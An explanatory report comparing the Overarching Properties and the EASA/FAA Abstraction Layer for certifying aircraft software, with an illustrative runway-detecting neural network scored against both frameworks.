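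The finished argument has about 50 linked claims. For Intent, the team treated the drone's control software as the stakeholder, since its requirements determine how accurate the predictions must be. They used the ground model as the standard of comparison, so much of the argument depends on that model being right. They expect reviewers to question the model, and they support it with a further argument about how engineers calibrated and validated it.

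The premises for Correctness largely mirror those for Intent. To show that the program is accurate enough, for example, the team would run tests across the drone's whole flight envelope and compare the results with those of the ground model. Any result outside a conservative margin would need a separate analysis to show that the drone could still fly safely. This comparison requires a trusted model, which developers of networks that recognise objects in camera images usually don't have.

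For Innocuity, the researchers first assumed that the program did nothing beyond what the record required. They then looked for defeaters and turned them into premises. One premise is that regression and robustness tests reveal any unexpected behaviour that the record does not cover. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because tests cannot show that no unexpected behaviour remains. Another premise is that the program avoids technologies that commonly cause unintended behaviour, and the team's list of these includes machine learning. The researchers say the argument would still be valid without this premise. But an applicant with a neural network would have to remove it and rely even more heavily on the tests.

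The researchers warn that people used to the current standards may need to change their mindset and state claims that can be true or false, instead of describing activities. For example, "the requirements cover all timing limits" is a claim that someone can dispute, while "we review the requirements" only describes an activity. They add that people can underestimate the importance of bindings, especially for common words such as "correct". They wrote the argument as text because diagrams distracted them while they were developing ideas, and added a simple diagram to show the overall structure, which they lost sight of with text alone.

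A specialist in arguments and an experienced certification designee, an engineer authorised to check compliance on the authority's behalf, did most of the writing. The researchers expect that companies adopting the method will need a similar pairing. They thanked two FAA staff members for essential contributions, but their research focused on writing the argument rather than evaluating it. It therefore provides little evidence about their main worry, that different officials might reach different decisions.

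In an earlier trial, in 2019, NASA's Mallory Graydon wrote an argument that SAFEGUARD, an existing geofencing system that keeps drones within permitted airspace, had the three properties. Daw and Holloway take this to show that the properties can be used to evaluate older systems. But because Graydon wrote the argument after the system was built, the trial could not test how well an argument guides a project from the start, or how an applicant and an authority would negotiate one.

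### How much argument a higher level needs

DO-178C adds objectives and requires stricter coverage at higher levels, but the definitions of the Overarching Properties are the same at every level. An argument that begins with the definition of Innocuity will therefore have much the same top-level premises whether a failure would be a nuisance or a catastrophe. Any difference has to come lower in the argument, from stronger evidence, more independent review or more thorough answers to possible defeaters.

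The constraints require the means of showing Intent to suit the DAL, and Wasson and Holloway suggest that higher levels may call for greater confidence. They acknowledge that it is "not yet clear" how this would work in a real project, and in their exercises they assume that an authority has already set the required confidence for each DAL. Setting it as a number would be difficult, because engineers do not normally calculate the probability that software is wrong.

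In a 2023 study, *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done*, Daw, Beecher and Holloway compared arguments at DAL A and DAL D for the controller of an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies an aircraft with power when the main engines are off. Daw and Holloway later cited the study as evidence that arguments can be adapted to different levels of criticality, though its title suggests that the work was not straightforward.

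The question is even harder for a neural network, because evidence about its internal structure adds little confidence. An applicant at level A would need to get the additional confidence from other evidence and persuade the authority that it was enough.

### Other trials and the question of approval

Daw and Holloway list several more trials on conventional software. Researchers applied the properties to a small demonstration drone with several subsystems and to a program that predicts an aircraft's path. Another team, working on an autopilot, used DO-178C for requirements written in ordinary language and the properties for those in formal notation. *Assuring safety in a flexible aerospace certification* (Daw and Beecher, 2023) moves from a single component to a whole system.

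Other teams have used the properties for development tools. A fault in a tool can introduce errors into aircraft software, so developers must have the tool qualified before they can rely on its output without checking all of it. AdaCore's QGen generates code from engineers' diagrams. Its developers based their argument on QGen's particular risks instead of following the standard list of objectives for tools. Another team did much the same for emmtrix Parallelization Studio, which divides a program between several processor cores. qDDSGen generates code for exchanging data between programs, and its developers hoped to reduce manual review and speed up certification.

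The QGen project was closer to ordinary certification than the research exercises were. In 2021, Daw and colleagues reported that Collins Aerospace and AdaCore were seeking to qualify QGen at the most demanding level for tools, with FAA oversight. Daw and Holloway included QGen in their 2025 survey but did not report that any authority had approved a product or qualified a tool based on such an argument.

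## The Abstraction Layer: twenty criteria drawn from existing standards

Unlike the Overarching Properties, which describe an acceptable product, the Abstraction Layer describes an acceptable development standard. Assessors use its twenty criteria to decide whether aircraft developers could follow another standard, such as one from the car industry, in place of DO-178C or DO-254. They compare the criteria with the processes that the other standard sets out, so they can start before anyone has proposed a particular product.

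### Who wrote it and why

The FAA and EASA have an equal share in the Abstraction Layer, though people often credit it to EASA. Senior managers at both agencies signed the terms of reference for a task force in June 2019, and the agencies co-chaired the task force. Two American trade associations, GAMA and AIA, and a European one, ASD, nominated its industry members.

EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) gives three reasons for the work. Manufacturers sometimes want to use components suppliers have developed to another industry's safety standard. New techniques may need standards that aviation authorities have not yet accepted. Companies had also complained informally that the existing standards were inflexible and burdensome.

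Applicants could already propose an alternative to DO-178C, but EASA approves such proposals product by product. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) sets the same condition for alternatives to DO-254. Approval for one product therefore does not entitle a company to use the same method on the next. The task force wanted a way to assess a standard once for all applicants.

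The task force finished a first version of the criteria in June 2021. It recommended trying them on ISO 26262 (the car industry's standard for functional safety), publishing them, and working out how the authorities could recognise a standard after an assessment. The agencies' joint management board agreed that month. The Canadian and Brazilian authorities and the manufacturers Bombardier and Embraer joined the task force for the second phase.

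The agencies completed the criteria in October 2023 and announced them that December. A companion document, EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024), explains how a standard could gain recognition. EASA lists it on its website as the second report because the agencies never published Report #2, which covered the ISO 26262 trial.

### Three steps from an activity to a criterion

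The task force split DO-178C and DO-254 into processes, such as planning and verification. For the activities in each process, it asked what developers do, what that achieves and why they do it. It used the result as a criterion and the reason as that criterion's rationale.

Structural coverage is a good example. The first answer below summarises the activity in DO-178C, and the other two paraphrase the finished criterion:

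1. What do developers do? They measure which parts of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised, and they investigate any part that the tests missed.
2. What does this achieve? Requirements-based verification reaches every element of the item.
3. Why do it? Developers need an objective measure of whether they have verified the whole item, which is different from having verified every requirement. They also need to rule out unexpected behaviour.

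The result is criterion 10, Detect Unintended Function. Its wording mentions neither code nor circuits, so it also covers elemental analysis, the equivalent activity for hardware in DO-254. EASA and the FAA regard a common set of criteria for software and hardware as one of the task force's main achievements.

The task force then wrote evaluation items for each criterion, which are more specific statements that an assessor can check against the text of another standard. Under criterion 10, one evaluation item calls for a well-defined method and gives structural or elemental analysis only as an example. A standard from another industry could use a different method, as long as that method also finds parts of the developed item that no requirement explains.

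Abstraction loses some detail. DO-178C requires stricter coverage at each level from C up to A. Criterion 10 has the same evaluation items for software at all three levels and requires only a measure that suits the type of element. If a standard required only statement coverage for the most critical software, an assessor would have to decide whether that was enough, with little guidance from the criterion.

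The task force deliberately left out the rules on how applicants deal with the certification authority, because no other industry's standard would contain them. Those rules still apply. The task force drew on the DO-178C supplement for model-based development but chose not to specifically analyse the supplements for object-oriented programming and formal methods.

Each rationale explains the purpose of a criterion, which is part of what Holloway and Graydon could not find in DO-178C. The rationales do not explain why meeting all twenty criteria should be enough. EASA and the FAA define the Abstraction Layer as a "complete set of criteria", but they base their claim of completeness on the successful record of the standards they drew it from.

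### The twenty criteria

The table follows the grouping in the EASA and FAA text, which calls the last group "transverse processes". Another standard may divide the work differently, because assessors can consider each criterion on its own.

| Group | Criterion | What the standard's processes must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1. Plan Definition | Plans are rigorous enough, and different people can follow them consistently |
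| | 2. Plan Agreement | Everyone concerned knows the plans and agrees to them |
| Specify | 3. Specify Requirements | Developers record a complete, correct and detailed understanding of what the item should do |
| | 4. Coordinate Emerging Functionality | Everyone concerned agrees to functions that arise during development |
| | 5. Specify Design | The architecture fits the requirements and the safety concerns |
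| Realize | 6. Requirements Realization | The finished item follows the requirements and architecture |
| | 7. Transformation Control | Intermediate steps allow people to find errors and unforeseen features |
| | 8. Document for Use | Users of a hardware device know its functions and limits |
| Verify | 9. Verify Requirements | Verification covers every requirement in the operating environment |
| | 10. Detect Unintended Function | Requirements-based verification reaches every element of the item |
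| Transfer | 11. Transfer | The people who manufacture or load the item have the information they need |
| Specific topics | 12. Tools | Development tools do not compromise the item or its verification |
| | 13. DA for HW COTS IP | Developers control the risks of using a hardware design bought from another company |
| | 14. Configuration Data Item | Separately developed data respect the limits set by the item that uses them |
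| | 15. User Modifiable Software | A user's changes cannot harm the parts that the user may not change |
| Supporting processes | 16. Feedback | People who find an error report it to the process that must correct it |
| | 17. Configuration Management | Developers can identify, retrieve and reproduce each version |
| | 18. Change Management | Developers control and track every change |
| | 19. Problem Reporting | Developers record, assess and deal with deficiencies |
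| | 20. Process Assurance | Someone independent confirms that people followed the plans |

"Emerging functionality" in criterion 4 means any function that does not come from the system's requirements. This includes the derived requirements that the Overarching Properties Working Group discussed under Innocuity. Under the Abstraction Layer, developers must agree on these functions with the system engineers and the safety assessors, even at level D.

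The criteria apply to standards for developing a single item or a small collection of closely connected items, such as a core processing platform. Safety engineers must still assess the aircraft and its systems separately.

### How the safety levels work

The Abstraction Layer has four safety levels, A to D, which correspond to the DALs. Each evaluation item begins with a label showing the levels it applies to. For example, "[A/B][C(SW)]" means levels A and B for both software and hardware, and level C for software only.

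To assign the levels, the task force considered what kind of mistake each evaluation item would catch. It distinguished five:

- Transformation errors arise when developers turn one description of the item into the next, such as system requirements into software requirements.
- Emerging or unintended errors come from added functions that may affect the intended ones.
- Global errors affect a whole set of outputs, as when two requirements contradict each other.
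- Local errors affect a single element, such as a requirement that nobody can verify.
- Interface errors occur where software, hardware and users meet.

The task force also separated direct evidence that an item behaves safely from measures that add confidence in that evidence. For instance, it classed the recording of emerging functions as direct evidence and required it at all four levels for software but only at levels A to C for hardware. EASA and the FAA draw no general conclusions from this classification, but they suggest it could become the basis for judging how dangerous a gap in a standard is.

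Many criteria include a "check" item, which requires the standard to provide a way to confirm that developers have done the work properly. A check applies only at the levels where the items it confirms apply. At levels A and B, someone other than the original author, or a separate tool, must carry out the check. The task force acknowledges that this simpler rule departs from DO-178C, which specifies independence separately for each objective.

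### Specifying and building the item

Under Specify Requirements, developers must establish and record what the item should do in its operating environment. This is meant to reduce the risk of unintended functions and of mismatches with the rest of the system, and to give the people who build and verify the item something to work from. The table summarises the evaluation items, with a dash where one does not apply.

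| Evaluation item for Specify Requirements | Software levels | Hardware levels |
|---|---|---|
| Developers correctly turn every system requirement allocated to the item into item requirements | A–D | A–D |
| They refine the requirements until programmers can write code directly from them | A–C | – |
| If they use a model, written requirements specify it | A–D | A–D |
| Requirements cover the use and configuration of bought-in devices and designs, including unused functions | – | A–C |
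| Links run in both directions between system and item requirements | A–D | A–D |
| Links run in both directions between any tiers of item requirements | A–C | A–C |
| Requirements record emerging functions and the reasons for them | A–D | A–C |
| Requirements are unambiguous, complete, correct and consistent | A–D | A–D |
| Someone can verify each requirement | A–C | A–C |
| Requirements capture every function and take account of the environment, interfaces and available resources | A–D | A–D |
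| Developers follow written standards for requirements | A–C | A–C |
| Check: someone looks for omissions, errors and unintended functions | A–D | A–D |

The second item gives developers some freedom in how many levels of requirements they write and what form those take. The team working on the caution light wrote a high-level requirement and then a low-level one that named the sensor signals. If a programmer could have written the line of code directly from the first requirement, the Abstraction Layer would not have required the second. Developers can also express requirements as a model, but written requirements must then specify the model, so the software's purpose is always written down somewhere above the code.

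Requirements Realization covers turning those requirements and the architecture into the item's final form, which for software is the executable code. Its purpose is to ensure that the item implements everything specified, has fully defined interfaces and fits within its available resources.

| Evaluation item for Requirements Realization | Software levels | Hardware levels |
|---|---|---|
| Developers produce the source code or detailed hardware design completely and correctly, in identified steps | A–C | A–C |
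| They produce the final form from that code or design, in identified steps | A–D | A–D |
| They implement the hardware design with representative manufacturing processes | – | A–D |
| Defined interfaces and electrical characteristics constrain the hardware | – | A–C |
| Developers take account of design features, including those added for testing | A–C | A–C |
| They identify unused functions and reduce any effect on safety | A–C | A–C |
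| Links run in both directions between requirements and the code or detailed design | A–C | A–B |
| Check: someone confirms the items above and compares the item's needs with the available resources | A–C | A–C |

At level D, this criterion requires software developers only to turn source code into executable code by identified steps. They do not have to show how the source code follows from the requirements. DO-178C makes the same distinction between levels D and C.

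The criterion on unused functions resembles Innocuity. But an assessor using the Abstraction Layer checks only whether a standard requires developers to look for such functions, which doesn't establish whether a particular product contains a harmful one.

### Controlling the steps and finding surplus functions

A transformation step is anything that brings an item closer to its final form, such as writing code from a requirement or compiling that code. Transformation Control requires enough intermediate steps for people to notice when a step introduces an error or an unforeseen feature. The number needed depends on the complexity of the technology and the design, and on safety.

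The criterion has four evaluation items:

1. Appropriate intermediate steps exist, wherever people can gain access to the process and observe it. (Software levels A–C, hardware levels A–D.)
2. Each step includes ways to prevent typical errors and keep the work consistent, such as a coding standard. (Levels A–C.)
3. Developers can check that the output of each step is correct relative to its input. They may combine the checks of several steps if they can justify doing so. (Levels A–C.)
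4. They can detect any additional function or unexpected behaviour that a step has introduced, for example by reviewing code or the reports from a tool. (Levels A–C.)

In the caution-light example, the programmer introduced the leftover `Maintenance_Mode` condition while writing the source code. Under the third item, a reviewer compares that code with the requirement, and under the fourth, the reviewer searches it for additions. Either check, done carefully, would find the condition before anyone ran a test.

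Detect Unintended Function offers a second chance to catch it if the reviewer misses it. Its two evaluation items apply to software at levels A to C and to hardware at levels A and B. The first requires developers to measure how much of the software or hardware requirements-based verification has exercised, using a method that suits its elements. For hardware, they must also define which part they will analyse and how finely they will divide it.

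They must then deal with each gap. They may justify it, for example by showing that the unexercised part belongs to an unused function and explaining how they deactivated that function. They may also send the problem back to the people who built the item, so that they can remove an unintended function, or to the people who verify the item. If the gap reveals a missing requirement, the problem goes back to the people who write requirements, under criterion 16, Feedback.

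The second evaluation item concerns intermediate representations of the item, such as a model from which a tool generates code. Developers need a way to ensure that these representations do not lead to unintended functions that affect safety.

Transformation Control and Detect Unintended Function have no evaluation items for level D software, so a standard intended only for that level could omit both and still satisfy the Abstraction Layer.

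### Scoring a standard

EASA and the FAA include a User Guide that suggests how to assess another standard. A trade association or standards body would set up a team of specialists from the aviation industry and the authorities. Experts in the other standard should advise the team but not join it, because they may be biased toward accepting it.

The team first reads the standard and learns how people use it. Small groups of two to four people then take the criteria one at a time and compare each evaluation item with the relevant passages. They record one of three results, separately for software and hardware where necessary:

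- Met: the standard fully covers the evaluation item.
- Partial: it covers some of the item, and the assessors note what is missing.
- Not met: it does not cover the item at all, and the assessors also note any passages that seemed relevant but proved not to be.

The whole team then discusses the results and tries to reach a consensus. A standard satisfies a criterion only if it meets every evaluation item that applies at the chosen safety level. If it misses any, it may partially satisfy the criterion, and the missing items become gaps that somebody must close.

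Suppose a railway standard requires developers to link each requirement to its code, but not to link each piece of code back to a requirement. The assessors would record "partial" for the Requirements Realization item on links. The gap matters because only the backward link exposes a condition such as `Maintenance_Mode`, which has no requirement to link to. An aircraft developer might close the gap by following the railway standard and adding backward links.

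The guide sets no pass mark. In a public webinar in May 2024, the task force said it expected that no outside standard would meet all the criteria. *Webinar Task Force SW&AEH "Abstraction Layer"* (Duvivier, 2024) suggests that assessors might recommend a standard for software alone, or only for levels C and D. The assessment therefore mainly lists what developers would have to add and proposes limits on where they could use the standard.

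The method depends heavily on judgement. The task force intended its criteria to be specific and measurable, but many evaluation items use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient". Two teams could disagree about these items, much as two officials could disagree about an argument based on the Overarching Properties. But disagreement about a standard arises only once, when the standard is assessed, whereas officials would have to judge a new argument for each application.

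### The trial on ISO 26262

The task force identified three standards that aviation companies seemed most likely to use. ISO 26262 came first, followed by an ASTM standard for software in unmanned aircraft and EN 50128, a European standard for railway software. The task force tried the criteria only on ISO 26262, within a limited scope.

The published documents give few details of the results. According to EASA and the FAA, the trial confirmed that the criteria worked and led the task force to improve or clarify a few of them. The webinar slides describe the trial as a proof of concept and the assessment as "incomplete". The task force gave the results to the two agencies but did not publish them, on the grounds that the trial's sole purpose was to validate the Abstraction Layer.

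One illustration in the User Guide may come from the trial. It shows a partly completed form for Specify Requirements, with section references that match the numbering of the hardware and software parts of ISO 26262. The form records "partial" for turning system requirements into item requirements, "met" for refining software requirements, and "not met" for written requirements that specify a model. The guide does not name the standard, so these entries may be only an example.

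The trial is reasonable evidence that a team can apply the criteria to a long standard from another industry. But the task force was testing its own criteria, so the trial cannot show whether an independent team would reach the same scores. Outsiders also cannot tell how far ISO 26262 falls short, which a company hoping to use car components would most want to know.

At least one company, Collins Aerospace, went ahead anyway. At the webinar, Chris Hubbs of Collins described an avionics product under development for a level D function. An automotive supplier already had suitable software and hardware developed under ISO 26262. Collins hoped to rely on the supplier's existing evidence and avoid the expense of reconstructing the records that DO-178C and DO-254 require.

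The project was at an early stage. In Duvivier's slides, Collins reports that it had held preliminary discussions with an FAA specialist and was still seeking access to the supplier's data. Hubbs warned that the evidence might not be good enough for the aviation authorities, even if the car industry accepted it. Assessing the text of a standard cannot resolve this doubt, because a supplier may follow a good standard badly or keep poor records.

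### From assessment to recognition

A favourable assessment does not allow anyone to use the standard. EASA and the FAA propose a longer route, which would end in new official guidance:

1. Aviation companies choose a standard through their trade associations, after establishing that enough of them want it.
2. Industry and the authorities form a working group, led by industry, with agreed terms of reference.
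3. The group assesses the standard and lists the gaps.
4. Industry and the authorities decide whether the likely benefits justify going further.
5. In a feasibility phase, they examine how other industries use the standard in practice and whether aviation companies could close the gaps at an acceptable cost.
6. In a preparation phase, the authorities write a generic FAA issue paper or EASA certification review item that explains how to close the gaps. Companies try it in real certification projects.
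7. When enough projects have succeeded, the two agencies develop a new AC and AMC that recognise the standard.

The feasibility phase exists because the text of a standard often doesn't show how people use it. Companies could bring finished components to the authorities as use cases, such as a graphics driver that a car supplier developed under ISO 26262. The components should come from several suppliers, so the authorities do not mistake one company's good habits for a strength of the standard.

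A company could also use the standard in a pilot certification project during this phase. The authority would write an issue paper or certification review item for that project alone, explaining how the applicant must fill the gaps. The Collins project might be one such pilot. The authorities would then combine the lessons from all the use cases and pilot projects in a public report that leaves out companies' confidential details.

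In the preparation phase, a generic issue paper or certification review item would, unlike an ordinary one, let EASA and the FAA apply the same solution to several projects and correct it before making it official. They say they must gain sufficient confidence, but not how many projects that would take.

The final documents would have the same status as those that now recognise DO-178C and DO-254. An applicant could then use the alternative standard, with the specified additions, without justifying it again for each product.

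Aviation companies have to want a standard enough to support it through all seven stages. The authorities do not expect to assess a standard at the request of a supplier from another industry that hopes to enter the aviation market. This is understandable given the work involved, but a small company with a useful component may struggle to find aviation companies to support its standard.

### Progress by late 2026

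There is no public sign that any standard has completed the route. The FAA's web page *Abstraction Layer Information*, last updated in April 2024, lists the two published reports but no recognised standard. EASA's corresponding page lists none either. Neither agency appears to have published a feasibility report for ISO 26262.

Boeing's Karen Brack said at the webinar that the time was right for a feasibility phase on hardware. She suggested starting with components such as data-bus interfaces and encryption devices, whose design has much in common with that of products in other industries. But Duvivier's slides present this as an opportunity and do not report that a working group had begun the phase.

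Meanwhile, the industry has continued to develop its own standards. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 243* (2024) sets up a committee on development assurance for electronic hardware, the subject of DO-254. Brack chairs the committee, and its government representative is the FAA's Brenda Ocker, who was also on the webinar's programme.

In July 2026, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) invited comments on a draft software standard for lower-risk uses, including drones, small aircraft and air taxis. The draft sets minimum expectations for software development without prescribing detailed methods. This is close to what the task force wanted from an alternative standard, but EUROCAE wrote the draft specifically for aviation, and the announcement does not mention the Abstraction Layer.

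The slow progress could have causes other than faulty criteria. The route takes years of cooperation, while a company that wants to use only one component can still ask for approval of an alternative on a single product. Aviation specialists may also find it easier to agree on a new standard of their own than to accept one they do not control.

### Limits in the text itself

The task force repeatedly says that the Abstraction Layer is not a new standard. Developers could not follow it, because it lists goals but not the activities needed to reach them. It is not a means of compliance either, and EASA and the FAA place it outside the regulatory framework. The agencies intend to keep control of the text and its copyright. The User Guide is not binding.

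An applicant therefore cannot get approval by showing that its own process satisfies the twenty criteria. Duvivier explains in the slides that the industry still needs detailed, recognised standards to prevent subjective assessments, ensure that companies are treated equally and avoid "endless discussions". Daw, Beecher and colleagues had similar worries about free-form arguments for the Overarching Properties. The task force addresses this by keeping general goals out of individual applications.

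EASA and the FAA do not expect officials to use the Abstraction Layer when certifying a particular product, since different officials might apply it differently. A pilot project can contribute evidence about a standard, but the official in charge would rely on the issue paper or certification review item written for that project.

The text also excludes artificial intelligence and machine learning. In a note to the introduction, EASA and the FAA say that the difficulties "go far beyond the development assurance topics" and that new concepts of "learning assurance" will need investigation. The exclusion is easy to overlook because the same introduction says the criteria will help to bring in novel technologies. When the agencies announced them, EASA certification director Rachel Daeschler likewise said the criteria would allow aviation to "embrace emerging technologies and techniques".

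The two positions are compatible, because the task force had in mind new technologies for which development assurance is still workable. The criteria assume that requirements specify what the item should do. At the webinar, Brack advised looking for standards that share this approach, with a specification, a structured design process and tests based on the specification. The agencies would therefore need different or additional criteria to judge a standard for machine learning, even one proposed by the aviation industry.

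## Top-down and bottom-up design applied to one trained network

The Overarching Properties Working Group worked top-down from what must be true of any product that deserves approval, while the Abstraction Layer task force worked bottom-up from what the existing standards already achieve. Their choices affect how much each text helps someone who wants to certify a neural network.

### Two starting points

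The three properties are defined without reference to code, requirements documents or any development method, so they apply unchanged to a trained model. But nobody has a track record of approving aircraft products based on them.

According to Daw and Holloway, however, the working group never tried to invent new principles. In their view, standards in most industries already aim to ensure that developers specify a product properly, and that the product does everything specified and nothing that it should not. The working group kept these general aims but dropped the processes that serve them, while the task force kept the processes and worded them more generally.

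The bottom-up method preserves practical detail. Few people would deduce from the three properties that developers need rules for tools, problem reports or software that users can modify.

The task force also relied on the successful record of the existing standards. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards themselves work. Experienced engineers, cautious system design and backup equipment may explain part of that record. If so, developers in another industry could follow a standard that satisfies all twenty criteria and still lack something that made aviation software safe. The record also comes from programs that people wrote, so it offers little support for programs that an algorithm fitted to data.

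In this field, "top-down" and "bottom-up" can also describe the order in which authorities issue guidance and approve products. Bezzecchi and colleagues used the terms this way in 2025, when they called the European approach to machine learning "top-down" and the American one "bottom-up". EASA publishes general guidance before it approves the first applications, while the FAA settles individual projects first and expects broader standards to follow. These labels can seem to reverse those used in 2021 by Delseny and colleagues, who contrasted EASA's "bottom-up" Abstraction Layer with the FAA's Overarching Properties.

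The two descriptions are compatible, because one concerns how people derived a set of criteria and the other how an authority introduces a technology. But the earlier contrast is still misleading, because the FAA co-wrote the Abstraction Layer, so the United States and Europe were never divided over whether to derive criteria top-down or bottom-up.

### Product or standard, argument or score

Officials who judge a product can reject a bad one however carefully its developers worked, and accept a good one made in an unusual way. Officials who judge a standard do the work once for all developers, but must then trust that following it will produce good products.

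That trust is harder to justify for machine learning. Two teams could follow the same training procedure with different images and produce networks of very different quality. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a similar concern from the FAA, which thinks the draft joint standard for machine learning emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed system.

The Overarching Properties allow evidence about process. Daw and Holloway say that an applicant can show Correctness either by testing the finished product against its specification or by following a development process that ensures it. They point out that current standards prescribe processes because experience has shown that those processes are sufficient. An applicant with a neural network has much less experience to cite, so they would probably have to rely more on evidence about the finished product.

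Choosing between an argument and a score involves a similar trade-off. A table of scores makes gaps easy to find and lets two teams of assessors compare their results line by line, but it doesn't include a reason why meeting every line would be enough. An argument has to include that reason, but its quality depends on the people who write and review it.

Some writers conflate the two methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, Sherifi (2024) describes both texts as based on good argumentation for certifying AI systems. That description fits the Overarching Properties but not the Abstraction Layer, which excludes AI and which assessors use to compare a standard with criteria.

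### What the properties demand of a runway detector

In an invented example, a camera in an aircraft's nose sends images to a neural network, which reports whether a runway is in view. The network's weights are fixed before flight. The team's first draft requirement reads, "On a daylight approach with at least five kilometres' visibility, the system shall miss no more than one visible runway in a thousand." The judgements that follow are illustrative, and no authority has made them.

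The requirement sets no limit on false reports. A network that answered "yes" to every image would satisfy the requirement, because it would never miss a runway. The record therefore does not capture what the pilots want, and the product lacks Intent. The team must add a limit on false reports.

The record must also define "in view". Stakeholders may disagree about whether a runway counts as in view when it is half hidden by cloud, or when it is closed and marked with crosses. The people who label the training images must decide the same cases, and if their labels differ from the record, the network will learn the labellers' definition.

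Daw and Holloway would also record the required robustness and the expected performance on new images as part of Intent. The miss rate of one in a thousand belongs there too, and somebody has to show that the pilots and the rest of the aircraft can tolerate it.

Correctness depends on how the team words the requirement. If the recorded requirement were to report every visible runway, one miss would violate it, and probably no network could comply. Permitting some error rate makes compliance possible, but the team then has to estimate the system's actual error rate by testing. The tests must cover the known abnormal conditions, such as rain on the lens or low sun, and must use the installed system or a representative environment. Daw and Holloway add that the applicant must justify why the chosen tests are sufficient.

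Innocuity is the hardest property to apply because it concerns any part of the implementation that the record does not require. Suppose the network has learned to associate runways with two long rows of lights, and reports a runway whenever the aircraft flies over a lit motorway at night. No particular weight contains this association, so it is hard to identify a part to which the property applies.

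One could say that the network needs all its weights to detect runways, so it has no surplus parts and automatically possesses Innocuity. The property would then be useless for the kind of defect that worries regulators. Alternatively, one could treat the behaviour as surplus, since the record covers only daylight approaches. Daw and Holloway take a similar view, treating the system's safety on inputs outside the tested range as a matter of Innocuity. Their reading is more useful, though it stretches the meaning of "part".

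On that reading, the team need not find what inside the network makes it mistake motorways for runways at night. The team could add a conventional check that disables the report at night, then argue that the network's night-time behaviour cannot affect the aircraft. The check would not help if the network also made this mistake by day. The daytime mistake would be a failure of Correctness, provided the team had set a limit on false reports.

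### Scoring the same network against the Abstraction Layer

The Abstraction Layer applies to standards, so this example assumes that a standards body has written down the team's method. In that method, developers write requirements, collect and label images, train the network, freeze it, convert it to code, compile the code and test the result. The table applies the four criteria explained earlier to this hypothetical standard. Like the judgements about the properties, the scores are illustrative.

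They concern only the trained model and treat its weights as part of the source code. "Doubtful" marks items on which assessors could reasonably disagree. The table leaves out items that ordinary methods would satisfy, items that do not arise, and the "check" items, whose results follow from the items they confirm.

| Criterion | Evaluation item | Levels A to C | Software at level D |
|---|---|---|---|
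| Specify Requirements | Turn system requirements into item requirements | Met | Met |
| | Refine requirements until code can come directly from them | Not met | Does not apply |
| | Make requirements complete and unambiguous | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| | Record emerging functions | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| | Make each requirement verifiable | Met, if enough tests are possible | Does not apply |
| Requirements Realization | Produce source code completely and correctly from the requirements | Partial | Does not apply |
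| | Produce executable code from source code | Met | Met |
| | Identify unused functions and limit their effects | Not met | Does not apply |
| | Link requirements and code in both directions | Not met | Does not apply |
| Transformation Control | Include enough intermediate steps | Doubtful | Does not apply |
| | Prevent typical errors | Met | Does not apply |
| | Check the output of each step against its input | Partial | Does not apply |
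| | Detect functions that a step has added | Not met | Does not apply |
| Detect Unintended Function | Measure coverage by a suitable method | Not met | Does not apply |
| | Prevent intermediate versions from leading to unintended functions | Not met | Does not apply |

Telling developers to do something is not enough for the standard to be rated "met". EASA and the FAA also expect it to describe the process in enough detail and to identify the resulting evidence. An instruction to link every weight to a requirement would fail, because nobody could explain how to do it.

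Nearly all the failures come from training. The team can check the conversion and compilation by running the same images through each version of the network and comparing the answers. Training turns thousands of labelled images into a large set of numbers. The team can measure how often the network agrees with the labels, but cannot inspect the numbers for a missing or extra function. The item on checking each step therefore scores "partial".

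The item on intermediate steps is doubtful because it applies only where people can access and observe the process. The team could save the weights after every hour of training, but nobody could read the copies. A lenient assessor might excuse the training step for that reason, while a stricter one might see the lack of anything readable as the main reason to reject the standard.

At level D, eleven of the fifteen items no longer apply to software, including every item that scored "partial" or "not met". Two doubtful items remain. Assessors might question whether a sentence about visibility and error rates is a complete requirement for recognising runways. But they could raise the same objection to a hand-written image-processing program, so the answer should not depend on whether the software uses a neural network.

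The other doubtful item is emerging functions. The motorway habit seems to fit, because it arises during training and does not come from the system's requirements. However, the Abstraction Layer separately defines unintended functionality as additional functions that are unexpected or undesired. On a narrow reading, developers at level D must record the additional functions they know about but need not search the network for others.

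### Comparison with a study of DO-178C

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel examined whether developers could satisfy DO-178C itself with a fixed neural network. They found that all the objectives for level D were achievable under certain assumptions.

Dmitriev and colleagues' main assumption is that system engineers train the network and give the finished model to the software team, who treat it as a set of low-level requirements and write code from it. Ordinary written requirements form the level above the model. They took this arrangement from an example in the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. It works at level D because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there.

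If the runway team adopted this arrangement, some scores in the table would improve, because the model would count as a refined requirement and programmers could produce code directly from it and link the two. But nobody could link the model to the written requirements above it, or review it for accuracy and consistency. The problem would move from the code to the requirements, and above level D the team would still have to solve it.

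The supplement also allows developers to run a model on test cases in place of some reviews. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that testing a network on a data set could similarly satisfy most of the objectives for verifying low-level requirements. Developers would also have to verify that the data set was correct and complete. The researchers concede that this leaves the problems of traceability and coverage unsolved.

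Dmitriev and colleagues' result for level D also depends on excluding parameter data files, a choice that is harder to defend. DO-178C requires any such file to be correct and complete even at level D, and they consider this impossible to verify for a large network. The Abstraction Layer similarly requires developers to verify separately developed configuration data at all four levels.

The runway team could therefore satisfy the level D rules by writing the network's weights into the source code as constants, but fail them by loading the same weights from a file, even though the network would give the same answers either way. This distinction may make sense for ordinary software, where a configuration file has a distinct purpose, but it does not measure how safe a neural network is.

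The Abstraction Layer's more general wording seems to be an advantage for structural coverage. A single input can execute all of a network's code, so Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can achieve DO-178C's coverage objectives and still learn little from doing so. The Abstraction Layer requires a measure that is "appropriate to the type of elements", so an assessor would have grounds to reject a standard that counted only lines of code. Researchers have proposed coverage measures for a network's nodes, but an assessor would still have to decide whether any of them was good enough.

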